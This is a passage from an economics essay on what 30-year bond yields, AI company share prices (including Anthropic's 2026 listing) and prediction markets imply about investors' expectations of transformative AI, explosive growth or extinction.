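The interest rate first rises during the boom, because building data centres increases demand for investment. In the May 2026 draft of Caballero's paper, the rate only stayed fairly high for a while before dropping sharply, but in the July revision it rises. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has described a similar sequence in remarks quoted by the economics blog MishTalk. She said strong investment may have raised the neutral rate (another name for the natural rate), and greater inequality could lower it later.

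A 30-year yield averages both phases. If investors expect short-term real rates of 5% for ten years and 1% for the next 20, the 30-year real yield is about 2.3%, ignoring any term premium. That is lower than if they expected a steady 3%, even though current short-term rates are higher.

We can't infer much from Caballero's mechanism about growth of 30% a year, because his model limits how much AI the economy can use, and growth stops at that limit. His equation for the interest rate includes the growth rate of the owners' consumption, so growth of 30% would add 30 percentage points to the rate. The owners' desire to save would have to offset all 30 points to keep the rate from rising. In the May draft, Caballero called the paper "a possibility argument" and did not claim to have conclusive evidence.

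### Government debt that gets safer

Treasury bonds are a claim on the US government's future tax revenue minus its future spending on everything except interest. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, so it could make the debt safer and push Treasury yields down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron make this case in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 essay in The Two Cents.

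Kung and his co-authors start from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth likewise raises revenue more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. An extra half point would hold debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172% in the official baseline.

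The essay gives two estimates of how much 0.1 points of extra growth would lower yields, 0.7 and 1.01 percentage points. The smaller estimate fits a 4% gain in value better, because it implies that the average Treasury bond has about six years left to maturity, which is close to the actual average.

A truly safe interest rate still rises in this account. Kung, Lustig and Paron let the real rate rise roughly one-for-one with productivity growth, and the gain in the value of the debt would be almost twice as large if they held that rate fixed. In the larger yield estimate, 0.39 points come from lower expected inflation, 0.44 from a lower term premium and 0.17 from extra willingness to pay for the convenience of Treasuries. TIPS yields already exclude expected inflation, so the effect on them would be smaller.

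The effect is also limited, because more growth cannot make a government's bonds any safer once investors are sure of being paid in full. Fiscal relief might lower a yield by a percentage point or two. That is enough to offset the rise from a modest chance of transformative AI, but not the 28 points that an expectation of near-certain explosive growth adds under log utility.

Even the modest version depends on Congress. The essay points out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years, and a future Congress could do the same with an AI windfall. The budget rules of thumb also describe ordinary productivity growth, in which wages rise. If AI replaced workers, income would shift to capital, which the US generally taxes more lightly than wages.

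Some evidence suggests that investors worry about US public finances. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries, and that Treasury prices fall on bad fiscal news. But Andrews and Farboodi report that the price of insurance against a US default has barely moved around AI model releases, and they count this as evidence against the fiscal explanation. Their objection would be stronger if default were the main danger, but a government that borrows in its own currency can instead let inflation erode its debt, which default insurance does not cover.

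### Growth that comes as new goods

An extra dollar means less to rich people because they have already bought what they want most. This may stop being true if AI keeps inventing new things to want. Someone who has every ordinary comfort might still pay a lot for another decade of health.

The effect on interest rates is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over N kinds of goods, and each kind becomes less valuable as they buy more of it. The value of an extra dollar then depends on spending per kind of good. If spending grows at rate *g* and the number of kinds at rate *n*, the growth term in the consumption-smoothing rule changes from γg to γ(g − n). With log utility, 1% impatience and growth of 30%, the safe rate is

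- 31% if there are no new kinds of goods,
- 11% if the number of kinds grows by 20% a year,
- 1% if it grows by 30% a year.

Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues now have an appendix acknowledging the models that Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024) developed, in which the variety of goods grows. The appendix also covers models in which consumers do not look ahead, and models in which people judge their consumption against that of the people around them. Either feature can weaken the link between growth and interest rates.

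Marginal Revolution's January 2025 blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes a version of the argument by Nicholas Decker. He notes that televisions have become cheaper and better, and imagines a future in which prices stay the same while quality rises sharply. A dollar would buy more satisfaction in that future than it does today, so people would save more now, and falling interest rates could signal that AGI is coming.

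The television example does not quite show that better products make an extra dollar more valuable. If quality doubles, each dollar buys more, but people are also closer to having had enough. Under log utility, the two effects cancel. With γ = 2, doubling the quality of everything halves the value of an extra dollar, which raises interest rates. Decker's argument requires AI to create wants that money cannot satisfy today, which is a stronger claim than that products will improve.

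New goods arrived throughout the decades that Chow and colleagues studied, and real interest rates were still about half a point higher for each extra point of expected growth. New goods could be one reason why rates rise less than one for one with expected growth. To cancel the effect of AI growth on rates altogether, new goods would have to make up a much larger share of that growth than they have of past growth. This is possible, since a cure for ageing would be unlike anything in the data, but investors would have to foresee it.

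### Saving against a bad outcome

The investment firm PIMCO suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may put more money into safe assets, holding interest rates down. The precautionary term in the consumption-smoothing rule is tiny when uncertainty follows a bell curve, but a small chance of a severe loss makes it much larger.

Under log utility, with 1% impatience and 2% growth, a ten-year bond would yield 3%. Suppose investors also see a 10% chance that their consumption will be half its present level in ten years. A dollar would be worth more than twice as much to them in that case as with 2% growth, so the bond's price rises by 14% and its yield falls to about 1.65%.

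This fear could conceal a belief in transformative AI. If investors also see a 14% chance that the bond's payoff will be worthless to them, because of extinction or enormous wealth, the yield returns to 3%. Someone who compared this yield with the baseline would conclude that investors had given AI no thought, when they saw a 24% chance that it would ruin or transform their lives.

The argument requires a disaster that people survive, in which the government still pays its debts and bond investors themselves are at risk. A retired couple with no wages to lose has less reason to worry about automation than a 30-year-old programmer, who probably owns few 30-year bonds. In a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty explain very little of the movement in yields around AI releases. But their model assumes that consumption growth follows a bell curve, so their result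 doesn't rule out fear of a rare, severe loss.

Investors could also protect themselves by buying shares in companies that would gain from AI if it hurt them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which AI shares are expensive because they offer this protection. (Chen states that an AI system wrote the paper, apart from a preface.) If investors prefer this kind of insurance, their fear will show up more in share prices and less in bond yields.

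### The floor under TIPS principal

The deflation guarantee on TIPS could lower their yields even if the true real interest rate did not change. The Treasury reduces their principal when consumer prices fall, but at maturity it pays either the adjusted principal or the original, whichever is larger. AI that made most goods very cheap could trigger this guarantee.

Suppose prices fall by 30% over the life of a new 30-year bond. The inflation-adjusted principal on $100 would be $70, but the holder is guaranteed $100, which buys 43% more than the original sum did. If investors see a 10% chance of this, the guarantee raises the expected real value of the final payment by about 4.3%, so they would accept a yield about 0.14 percentage points lower.

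The true effect is probably even smaller. If the deflation comes with explosive growth, the guarantee pays out when the holder is already rich. The Federal Reserve also aims for 2% inflation and would try to stop prices from falling for decades. And the guarantee covers only the original principal, so an older bond whose principal has grown from $100 to $150 gets no benefit until prices fall by a third. The guarantee is a reason to be careful when interpreting small movements in the yields of new TIPS, but it can't explain why real yields are far below 30%.

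### Borrowing to build data centres

Companies that expect AI to be profitable want to invest now, and they compete with everyone else for funds, which pushes interest rates up. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle planned to spend about $700 billion in 2026, roughly 70% more than in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Caballero's May draft cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that spending on US data centres and their power supply and equipment could average 2.8% of GDP a year until 2032, compared with an average of 2.4% for railway construction during its boom.

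Until 2024 the technology companies paid for most of this out of their own cash flow. Their bond issuance averaged $28 billion a year in 2020–2024, then rose to about $120 billion in 2025 and exceeded that in the first half of 2026 alone, according to DWealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*. By June, Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) was attributing part of the year's rise in Treasury yields to the increase in new bonds.

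The maturity of AI companies' debt affects interest rates, as does the amount. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, an analysis by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes how AI borrowing leaves investors holding more long-term interest-rate risk. Companies sell long-dated bonds, and swaps convert floating-rate loans from private lenders into fixed-rate debt. Investors want a higher return for taking on that risk, which raises long-term yields even if growth expectations stay the same.

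There is reason to doubt that this explains most of the rise. By early September, the largest technology companies had borrowed nearly $280 billion for AI, equal to less than 1% of marketable Treasury debt. According to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), AI bonds push up Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as close substitutes. Many of the technology companies' bonds now pay a wider margin over Treasuries than they did in autumn 2025, which suggests that investors see the two as less alike.

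Companies can borrow for data centres without believing in transformative AI, so investment demand can raise bond yields even when markets don't expect it. If markets do expect transformative AI, the mechanisms that lower rates can offset the resulting rise in yields.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Most of these models weaken the link between interest rates and growth, but not the link between interest rates and extinction. Extinction would leave neither workers nor shareholders alive to use their savings or buy new goods. A low real yield is therefore better evidence against expected extinction than against expected growth, although fiscal relief or fear of poverty could still keep yields low despite a moderate extinction risk. Each mechanism should also have observable effects beyond the level of yields.

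| Mechanism | Direction of safe rates | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers miss the gains | Flat or down at every maturity | Expected returns on shares rise to 20% or more |
| Race to own capital | Sharply up, even for one-year loans | Households save more while the ordinary return on capital falls |
| Rich households save more | Up during the build-out, down later | Long-dated forward rates fall below near-term rates as owners' share of income rises |
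| Government debt gets safer | Treasury yields down, truly safe real rates up | Treasury yields fall relative to those of governments with sound finances |
| New kinds of goods | Flat or down | People who expect to be much richer save more, including those with secure incomes |
| Saving against a bad outcome | Down | Saving rises most among workers whose jobs AI threatens |
| Floor under TIPS principal | TIPS yields slightly down, true real rate unchanged | New TIPS yield less than old ones that mature on the same date |
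| Borrowing for data centres | Up | Long-term Treasury yields rise relative to swap rates when companies sell more bonds |

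## Choosing between bonds, shares and prediction markets

Thirty-year government bonds avoid problems that make it hard to infer beliefs about AI from share prices and prediction markets. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy would presumably want to own shares in the companies that build it, but a share price depends on how much profit one company makes, whether its shareholders get to keep it and how much they will value the money. A contract that pays out when AI reaches some milestone seems more direct, but it is useful only if the milestone is well defined, and a long wait for the result can distort its price.

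### Why good AI news can lower a share price

In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called extracting expectations about AI from share prices "simply futile". One of their reasons is that a share is worth its future profits divided by the rate at which investors discount them (P = D/r), and transformative AI could raise both.

Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as big as it would otherwise have been, and one company's profits grow in step. People are then ten times richer and value each extra dollar 10^(−γ) times as much, where γ is risk aversion. The value of the share changes by a factor of

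10 × 10^(−γ) = 10^(1−γ)

With log utility (γ = 1), the two effects cancel and the price does not change. With γ = 0.5, the share roughly triples in value, and with γ = 2, it loses 90%.

The appendix reverses this condition by linking falling share prices to an "intertemporal elasticity of substitution" above one. That elasticity is 1/γ here, so prices fall when it is below one. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane, who thinks faster growth lowers share prices in practice. Their own later regressions suggest that it raises them, because a γ of about 0.53 would make the price of the share in this example almost triple. Since faster growth could move share prices either way, their direction is poor evidence for or against explosive growth.

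Extinction would make every share worthless, but good news about profits can keep that risk from showing in share prices. If investors come to see a 20% chance of extinction before a company pays out anything, but also expect its profits to be worth 25% more if everyone survives, its share price does not move (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

Share prices also depend on how much of the company's earnings shareholders expect to keep. Chow and colleagues think a government might well nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, and point out that OpenAI had committed to capping its investors' profits. A government is most likely to step in when the profits are enormous, so a share price reflects the prospect of moderate success more fully than the prospect of transformative AI.

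### Comparing AI shares with other shares

The appendix had cited a tweet by Matthew Barnett about semiconductor shares. Barnett replied that share prices make sense only relative to each other. If investors expect transformative growth, chip companies should become more profitable than the average company, so their shares should rise relative to the market. Most chip companies are publicly listed, are hard for private rivals to displace, and sell to whichever laboratory is winning. Barnett added that NVIDIA's shares had risen about 161% since his tweet, less than a year earlier. The 2023 essay had given 162% as the return from betting on real interest rates over a much longer period.

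His proposal removes much of the discounting problem. A higher discount rate reduces the value of both groups of shares, so it largely drops out of the ratio between them. The cancellation is imperfect because AI companies expect more of their profits in the distant future, where discounting has a larger effect. Extinction risk mostly drops out too, so the ratio is a poor measure of it.

The remainder measures how much of the economy's profit investors expect AI companies to earn. That could double in an economy growing at 2% a year if AI companies took business from software firms and consultancies. There is also no way to observe what NVIDIA would be worth if investors gave AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) no chance, as a reader of Chow and colleagues pointed out when the company was worth about $400 billion.

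### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that others have the right to acquire, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In early December the shares stood 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is about $120 a share, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion.

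A rough calculation shows how fast the company has to grow to justify this price. All amounts are in today's money.

1. Investors want a real return of 8% a year and receive no dividends for ten years. The company must then be worth $4.7 trillion in 2036.
2. By then it is a mature company worth 20 times its annual profit, so it must earn $235 billion a year.
3. If 30% of revenue is profit, it needs revenue of about $780 billion.
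4. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It has to grow 11.5-fold, or about 28% a year for ten years.

The required revenue growth depends on the return investors demand and the company's starting value. If investors demand 15% a year because the company is risky, revenue has to grow by 36% a year. The starting value is uncertain. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) put it at about $1.4 trillion on 1 December, which would require growth of only 22% a year at an 8% return.

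Growth of 28% a year for a decade would be exceptional for a company, but it would not require exceptional economic growth. NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). That is an annual rate of $261 billion, more than Anthropic needs in 2036, and NVIDIA reached it while the US economy was growing at an ordinary pace. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said AI companies could make a lot of money and keep growing very fast in something like the late-1990s boom, without economic growth of 30%.

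The same price is also consistent with transformative AI. Suppose investors are certain that the economy will grow by 30% a year for the next ten years. They expect to be 13.8 times as rich by 2036, compared with 1.2 times as rich if growth is 2%. Under log utility, a dollar of profit would then be worth only 9% as much to them as it would with 2% growth, so Anthropic would have to earn about $2.7 trillion a year to justify its price. US GDP would have risen from about $31.5 trillion to $434 trillion, so those profits would be about 0.6% of GDP, the same share needed to justify the price if growth is 2%.

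Under log utility, the price therefore depends on the fraction of the economy that investors expect Anthropic to take, not on the economy's size. Opinions on that fraction vary a lot. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and fell to around $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In the calculation above, that fall reduces the required growth from about 27% to 25% a year. Analysts' early estimates ranged from a fair value of $92 to a two-year target of $155.

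### Which companies investors can buy

In 2023 Chow and colleagues imagined that investors expected transformative AI within 12 months, but only from OpenAI. No share index would have reflected that expectation, because OpenAI was private. Anthropic's listing has weakened this objection to using share prices, but OpenAI was still unlisted in early December 2026. On 8 June it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Exame reports that OpenAI has since moved its target from 2026 to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

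Investors could buy indirect stakes before these listings. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offer price, and NVIDIA holds $65.5 billion of investments, mostly in private companies. But investors who buy Amazon shares for the Anthropic stake also get a stake in its warehouses and delivery business.

Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI shows how hard it is to infer investors' expectations for an AI lab from the share price of a company that has a stake in it. A reader of Chow and colleagues noted rumours that Microsoft could receive at most $105 billion in revenue from the deal. Because Microsoft was trading at about ten times its annual revenue, he estimated that its value could rise by $1 trillion, or 60%. Another reader replied that the revenue would arrive over several years. If it were spread over ten years, it would add about 6% to Microsoft's value.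 The shares rose about 1% when Microsoft announced the deal. Investors may have doubted OpenAI's prospects, or the price may already have reflected the deal, which they had been expecting.

Investors still have only partial access to Anthropic. The company sold about 980 million shares, roughly 7% of those outstanding, and most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling. Founders and other large holders may have to wait a year. Enthusiastic buyers can push up the price of the few shares on sale while holders who think it is too high cannot sell. Public shareholders also have little power over what the company does with its profits, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors.

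Even if AI transforms the economy, the largest gains may not go to these companies. If several laboratories sell equally good models, competition will drive prices down towards costs, leaving developers with ordinary profits and customers with most of the benefit. Owners of scarce land and power supplies could also do better than the developers.

### Buying AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay a high price for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. In Chen's model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to the typical household, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple at the same moment, so AI shares pay off when the household is poorer and values money most.

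If the chance of such an event is 1% a year and there is no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of these events cause extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because investors can't benefit from insurance if they die.

Nearly all of the valuation gap arises because the household values AI shares as insurance against a fall in its share of the economy. If that share stayed the same as the economy grew, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares would be only about 4% higher than that of other shares under Chen's formula. An analyst who ignored the insurance motive would greatly overestimate how large or likely investors expected AI profits to be.

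The insurance motive is strong because the household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. New listings such as Anthropic's should weaken the motive slightly. For some extreme outcomes, such as total consumption rising tenfold while the typical household's consumption halves, the model gives no finite price for AI shares, so it can't turn an actual share price into a probability of transformative AI.

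### Inferring growth from capital spending

A manager who orders a data centre is betting that AI will earn enough to pay for it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this idea to infer what managers believe about productivity. They start with capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and which they estimate will total $2,452 billion over 2024–2027. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year in their model, so steady spending of $155 billion would maintain a stock of $620 billion. They then ask how large a jump in productivity would justify the new spending:

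(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old equipment that survives the first year, and the 1.75 covers the new stock plus three years of replacements.

The 2.7-fold jump applies to a sector that made up only about 3% of the economy, so it adds just 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get larger gains by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One extra jump raises the total gain to 20%, and two raise it to 58%. They call the case with two extra jumps "singularity", though it adds only 8.3 percentage points a year to growth on average, well short of transformative AI. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, not because the spending data imply it.

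They use share prices for the years after 2030. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index traded at 94 times their dividends, a dividend yield of about 1%. Adding a 5% risk premium to a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% gives a required return of about 8%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year in the long run. With a 3% premium, the growth needed would be below 5%. The dividend yield was also close to 1% at the height of the dotcom boom in 2000, and a decade of slow growth followed.

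Wachter and Wachter's paper also contains a tension, because they calculate the effect on interest rates using preferences under which a claim on the whole economy's consumption always trades at the same multiple of that consumption, however likely a boom is. If investors have those preferences, a high multiple is not evidence of growth.

In the version of the model in which AI has become the whole economy, with risk aversion of 3, the chance of further booms raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, but it raises the extra return on shares by about three percentage points. The possibility that no boom comes holds down bond yields. A modest rise in real rates is therefore compatible with average expected growth of 7%, but not with near-certain growth of 30%.

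Managers can also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, or a race in which each company invests as though it will win. Their formula, applied to each company separately, gives a productivity jump of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. Share prices may offer little independent confirmation, because in Caballero's model optimistic share prices cause companies to invest more. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said "We're in a bubble" in an interview for The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*, although he also believes AI is creating real economic value.

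### Reading bonds and shares together

Some beliefs that look alike in one market look different in another.

| What investors come to expect | 30-year real yield | AI shares relative to other shares | Shares as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Up | Unchanged or slightly down | Down |
| Explosive growth that bond buyers share | Sharply up | Up if AI companies keep their profits | Up, down or unchanged |
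| A profitable AI boom with ordinary growth | Slightly up | Up | Up |
| AI that makes most investors poorer | Down | Up | Up in Chen's model |

A real yield of about 3.5% and high prices for AI shares fit an ordinary boom best. But hopes of explosive growth and fears of poverty push yields in opposite directions, so a mixture of the two could produce the same pattern. Extinction is easier to distinguish, because if investors came to think it much more likely, real yields would rise and almost all share prices would fall at the same time. An ordinary rise in interest rates can have the same effect, though.

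### Contracts that pay on an AI milestone

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, offer contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders don't have to predict which company will profit, but what the price means depends on how the contract defines the event.

Prediction market contracts work best when a referee can check the result quickly, for example by looking up which company's model leads a public ranking on a given date. But a model can lead a ranking without being transformative. A contract that pays when a company announces AGI is closer to the question, but the company decides what to announce and may have commercial reasons to do it early or late. A contract that pays if US GDP grows by more than 15% in a calendar year would be much closer, but traders might have to wait decades for the result.

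Prediction markets can misprice distant events because correcting the price ties up money for years. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents. The trader could bet against the event by paying 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does not happen. The expected payout is 95 cents, a return of 1.7% a year. A government bond paying 5% a year is a better investment, so the trader has little reason to make the bet that would help correct the price.

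The table shows how this problem grows with time if the trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest on the money.

| Time until the contract expires | Trader bets on the event below | Trader bets against it above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 3 years | 4.3 cents | 17.9 cents |
| 10 years | 3.1 cents | 41.7 cents |
| 30 years | 1.2 cents | 78.0 cents |

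A trader does nothing when a contract's price is between the most they would pay for it and the least they would sell it for. A few enthusiasts could therefore keep a ten-year contract at 30 cents even if everyone else thought the chance was 5%, so long-dated contracts on unlikely events tend to be too expensive. An exchange can narrow the range of prices at which traders do nothing by paying interest on their money, and traders who expect to sell early will trade on a smaller mispricing. Neither helps much if few people trade the contract.

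A distortion in the opposite direction arises because a contract on explosive growth pays out when its holder is already rich and extra money is worth less to them. Its price is therefore a state price, which may be far below the probability of explosive growth. Paying interest on deposits doesn't correct this.

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct cannot work, because nobody would be left to collect. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is a bond. A person who expects extinction can still profit by borrowing $100 today and promising to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives, an interest rate of 7.2% a year.

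### Forecasts without money

Metaculus is a website that collects probability forecasts and scores them for accuracy. Its users don't buy contracts, so they don't tie up money and have no reason to lower a forecast because they expect to be rich when the event occurs. Their forecasts can be read as probabilities without a theory of what a dollar will be worth then.

Wachter and Wachter cite a Metaculus median date for AGI of about 2028 as of March 2026, compared with about 2060 four years earlier. The middle half of the March 2026 distribution ran from late 2026 to 2031. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Neither question is about 30% growth or extinction, so neither date is a forecast of transformative AI as defined here.

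The lack of money also removes the main reason for trusting a market, which is that traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. A Metaculus user who thinks everyone else is wrong can only submit another forecast. Users care about their scores and reputations, which may be enough for questions that resolve within a year or two. But a careless forecast about the 2040s will have almost no effect on either for a long time, and no user will ever receive points for correctly forecasting extinction.

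## Asking whether the traders who set the price have modelled the outcome

Only people who have worked out that a price is wrong will try to profit from correcting it. Anyone who wants to infer the probability of transformative AI from a bond yield therefore has to ask whether bond traders have worked out anything about transformative AI. In January 2023, a reader of the essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish commented that bond traders had not.

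### The argument from trader cognition

The reader compared long-term interest rates with share prices, which forecast company results well. The argument has five steps:

1. Share prices forecast company results well because many people study companies, including their products, their managers and the markets they sell to.
2. Traders who do this well attract more money to manage, so their views have more effect on prices.
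3. A price is a combination of traders' thinking, weighted by the money behind it, and has no other source of information.
4. Almost no trader has a probability of transformative AI, whether in their head or in a spreadsheet. The few who do control too little money to move interest rates.
5. Long-term interest rates therefore tell us nothing about the probability of transformative AI.

The first two steps describe a system that learns from feedback. Companies in the S&P 500 report results quarterly, which gives investors about 2,000 chances a year to find out which analysts forecast well. They have had no such chance with transformative AI. Even if every bond trader had estimated its probability, nobody would know whose estimate to trust, and the better forecasters would not yet have gained any capital from being right.

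### What traders were thinking about

The evidence from 2023 on whether traders had considered transformative AI is thin. Another commenter on the essay by Chow and colleagues claimed to trade interest rates for a large hedge fund and agreed that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a massive rise in growth. According to this trader, interest rates do not reflect even well-known events more than a year or two ahead, such as the Y2K computer problem or a contentious election in Italy. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that these traders did not discuss transformative AI because an event expected in 2040 is too far away for them to care about.

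Other readers found it hard to believe that so few traders had thought about the subject, since AI was constantly in the news and the arguments for short timelines were public. One reader recalled that the Japanese investment company SoftBank had justified its technology investments with something like a belief that transformative AI was coming soon. Another pointed out that many employees of the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, a forum where AI has long been debated. Someone replied that Jane Street does not make years-long bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

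That reply matters because trader cognition means modelling by people or programs whose trades affect the price. It doesn't include a Jane Street employee reading about AI at the weekend, or a technology investor who never trades Treasury bonds. By this standard, the first commenter was probably right about 30-year bonds in 2023.

The claim is too sweeping for 2026, because strategists at banks such as ING now estimate how much of the rise in yields comes from hopes that AI will raise growth. But they can do that by considering only ordinary productivity gains, not growth of 30% a year or extinction.

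### What the price contains if nobody has modelled the outcome

Suppose almost no bond trader has ever estimated the probability of transformative AI. Their bond prices could still mean several things:

- **The price contains no probability.** Traders have never asked the question, so there is no answer to find.
- **The price contains a default probability near zero that nobody chose.** A pension fund whose spreadsheet assumes 2% growth every year until 2056 gives explosive growth no chance, even if the person who built the spreadsheet never thought about it.
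- **The price contains probabilities formed indirectly.** Traders revise their forecasts of productivity, capital spending or profits when AI improves, so their trades respond to AI even if they have never heard of AI timelines.

A trader who leaves an outcome out of a valuation pays the same price for a bond as one who is certain that the outcome won't happen. Traders may have no probability in mind, but anyone who pays full price for a 30-year bond is acting as though the probability were zero, and will lose money if that turns out to be badly wrong.

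The argument from trader cognition shows at most that the price reflects a default nobody chose. To conclude that we can't learn anything from the price, it must also assume that traders' indirect forecasts contain no information about AI, and the comment gives no reason to think so. A bond trader who expects AI to speed up productivity growth has put some information about AI into the price.

The information may have very little to do with transformative AI, though. Suppose a trader's forecast of annual growth is a bell curve centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Impressive AI results persuade the trader to move the centre to 3%. The chance of growth above 5% rises from about 0.1% to 2.3%, so the forecast has responded to the news. But growth of 30%, which was 28 standard deviations from the centre, is now 27 away and still practically impossible. Ordinary good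 news will not make this trader take such growth seriously, because the model was built for an economy that never grows that fast. A productivity forecast also leaves out extinction.

Indirect forecasts would work better if transformative AI arrived gradually. If growth passed through 4%, 6% and 10% on its way to 30%, traders would revise their models as it rose, and yields would start to rise before anyone had to accept an argument about AI timelines. If AI capable of causing explosive growth or extinction arrived suddenly, traders would have seen no earlier rise in growth to prompt those revisions.

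The comment therefore overstates its case, but it still weakens the essay's claim that markets are "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. Traders can only reject a forecast they have considered, and a low yield alone can't show that any of them have.

### Whether the argument denies market efficiency

One reader replied that denying that traders have thought about transformative AI is the same as rejecting the efficient market hypothesis. Anyone who thinks traders have ignored the public arguments for short timelines is making an exception to the hypothesis's semi-strong form, at least for AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were writing for people who accept that form, so the reader thought the comment had missed the point.

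The reply is correct only if "public information" includes everything that follows from public facts, which is far too strong a hypothesis. The best first move in chess follows from the public rules, but nobody knows what it is. Chow and colleagues defend the more modest claim that investors should not expect to make money systematically by trading on public information. They also treat efficiency as a question of how quickly information spreads. On their version of efficiency, neglecting AI is inefficient only if somebody could profit from the neglect.

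If traders cannot profit from a correct AI timeline, those who ignore the subject are behaving as the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) predicts. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why there might be no profit. A bet on short timelines ties up investors' money until it is of little use to them, because by then they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Investors who expect this would do better to spend more now.

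Another commenter imagined a bond trader who hears a warning that AI will kill everyone without much notice. If the warning is right, the trader will not live to enjoy the profit from betting on it, and if it is wrong, the trade loses money and the trader may lose their job.

Share prices become accurate about company profits because analysts who are right end up with more money to invest, and so more influence on prices. The same process would gradually remove the best-informed people from the bond market if they correctly expected extinction, because they would sensibly spend their savings and have less left to invest.

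The rejoinder is much weaker if transformative AI gives some warning. A trader who has bet against long-term bonds can profit once other investors start to expect transformative AI, even if it hasn't arrived. By Chow and colleagues' rough calculation, a fund of long-dated TIPS would lose about 60% of its value if real yields rose by three percentage points. If yields rose that much five years before transformative AI arrived, somebody who had bet against the fund would have five years to enjoy the winnings, but a rise only a week before would make the bet pointless.

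The reader who equated the two beliefs also argued that if traders had found no way to profit from AI timelines, there would be signs that firms had thought hard about the problem and explicitly concluded that they could not trade on it. This expects too much, because a trading desk whose bets last a few months can dismiss every question about 2045 at once, without investigating any of them.

A comment that grouped the objections to the essay made a better point. Everyone who tries to beat the market believes they have noticed something others have missed. If an unfamiliar idea could never affect prices, no such bet would pay off. This is a good reason to doubt that investors would ignore transformative AI forever. It is a weaker reason to trust today's yield, because investors can discover a mistake about a company's profits within months, when it reports its next results, while a mistake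 about AI timelines could last for decades.

If traders ignore transformative AI because they can't profit from studying it, the bond market may be efficient in the sense that it offers no easy money, but its prices may also contain no useful information about AI. Chow and colleagues offered a choice between believing the market and betting against it, but someone who accepts this rejoinder can reasonably do neither.

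### Why somebody has to pay for information

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that prices cannot reflect all information when it costs money to gather. If they did, nobody would pay to gather information, because they could learn the same things for free from the price, and prices would then have no information to reflect.

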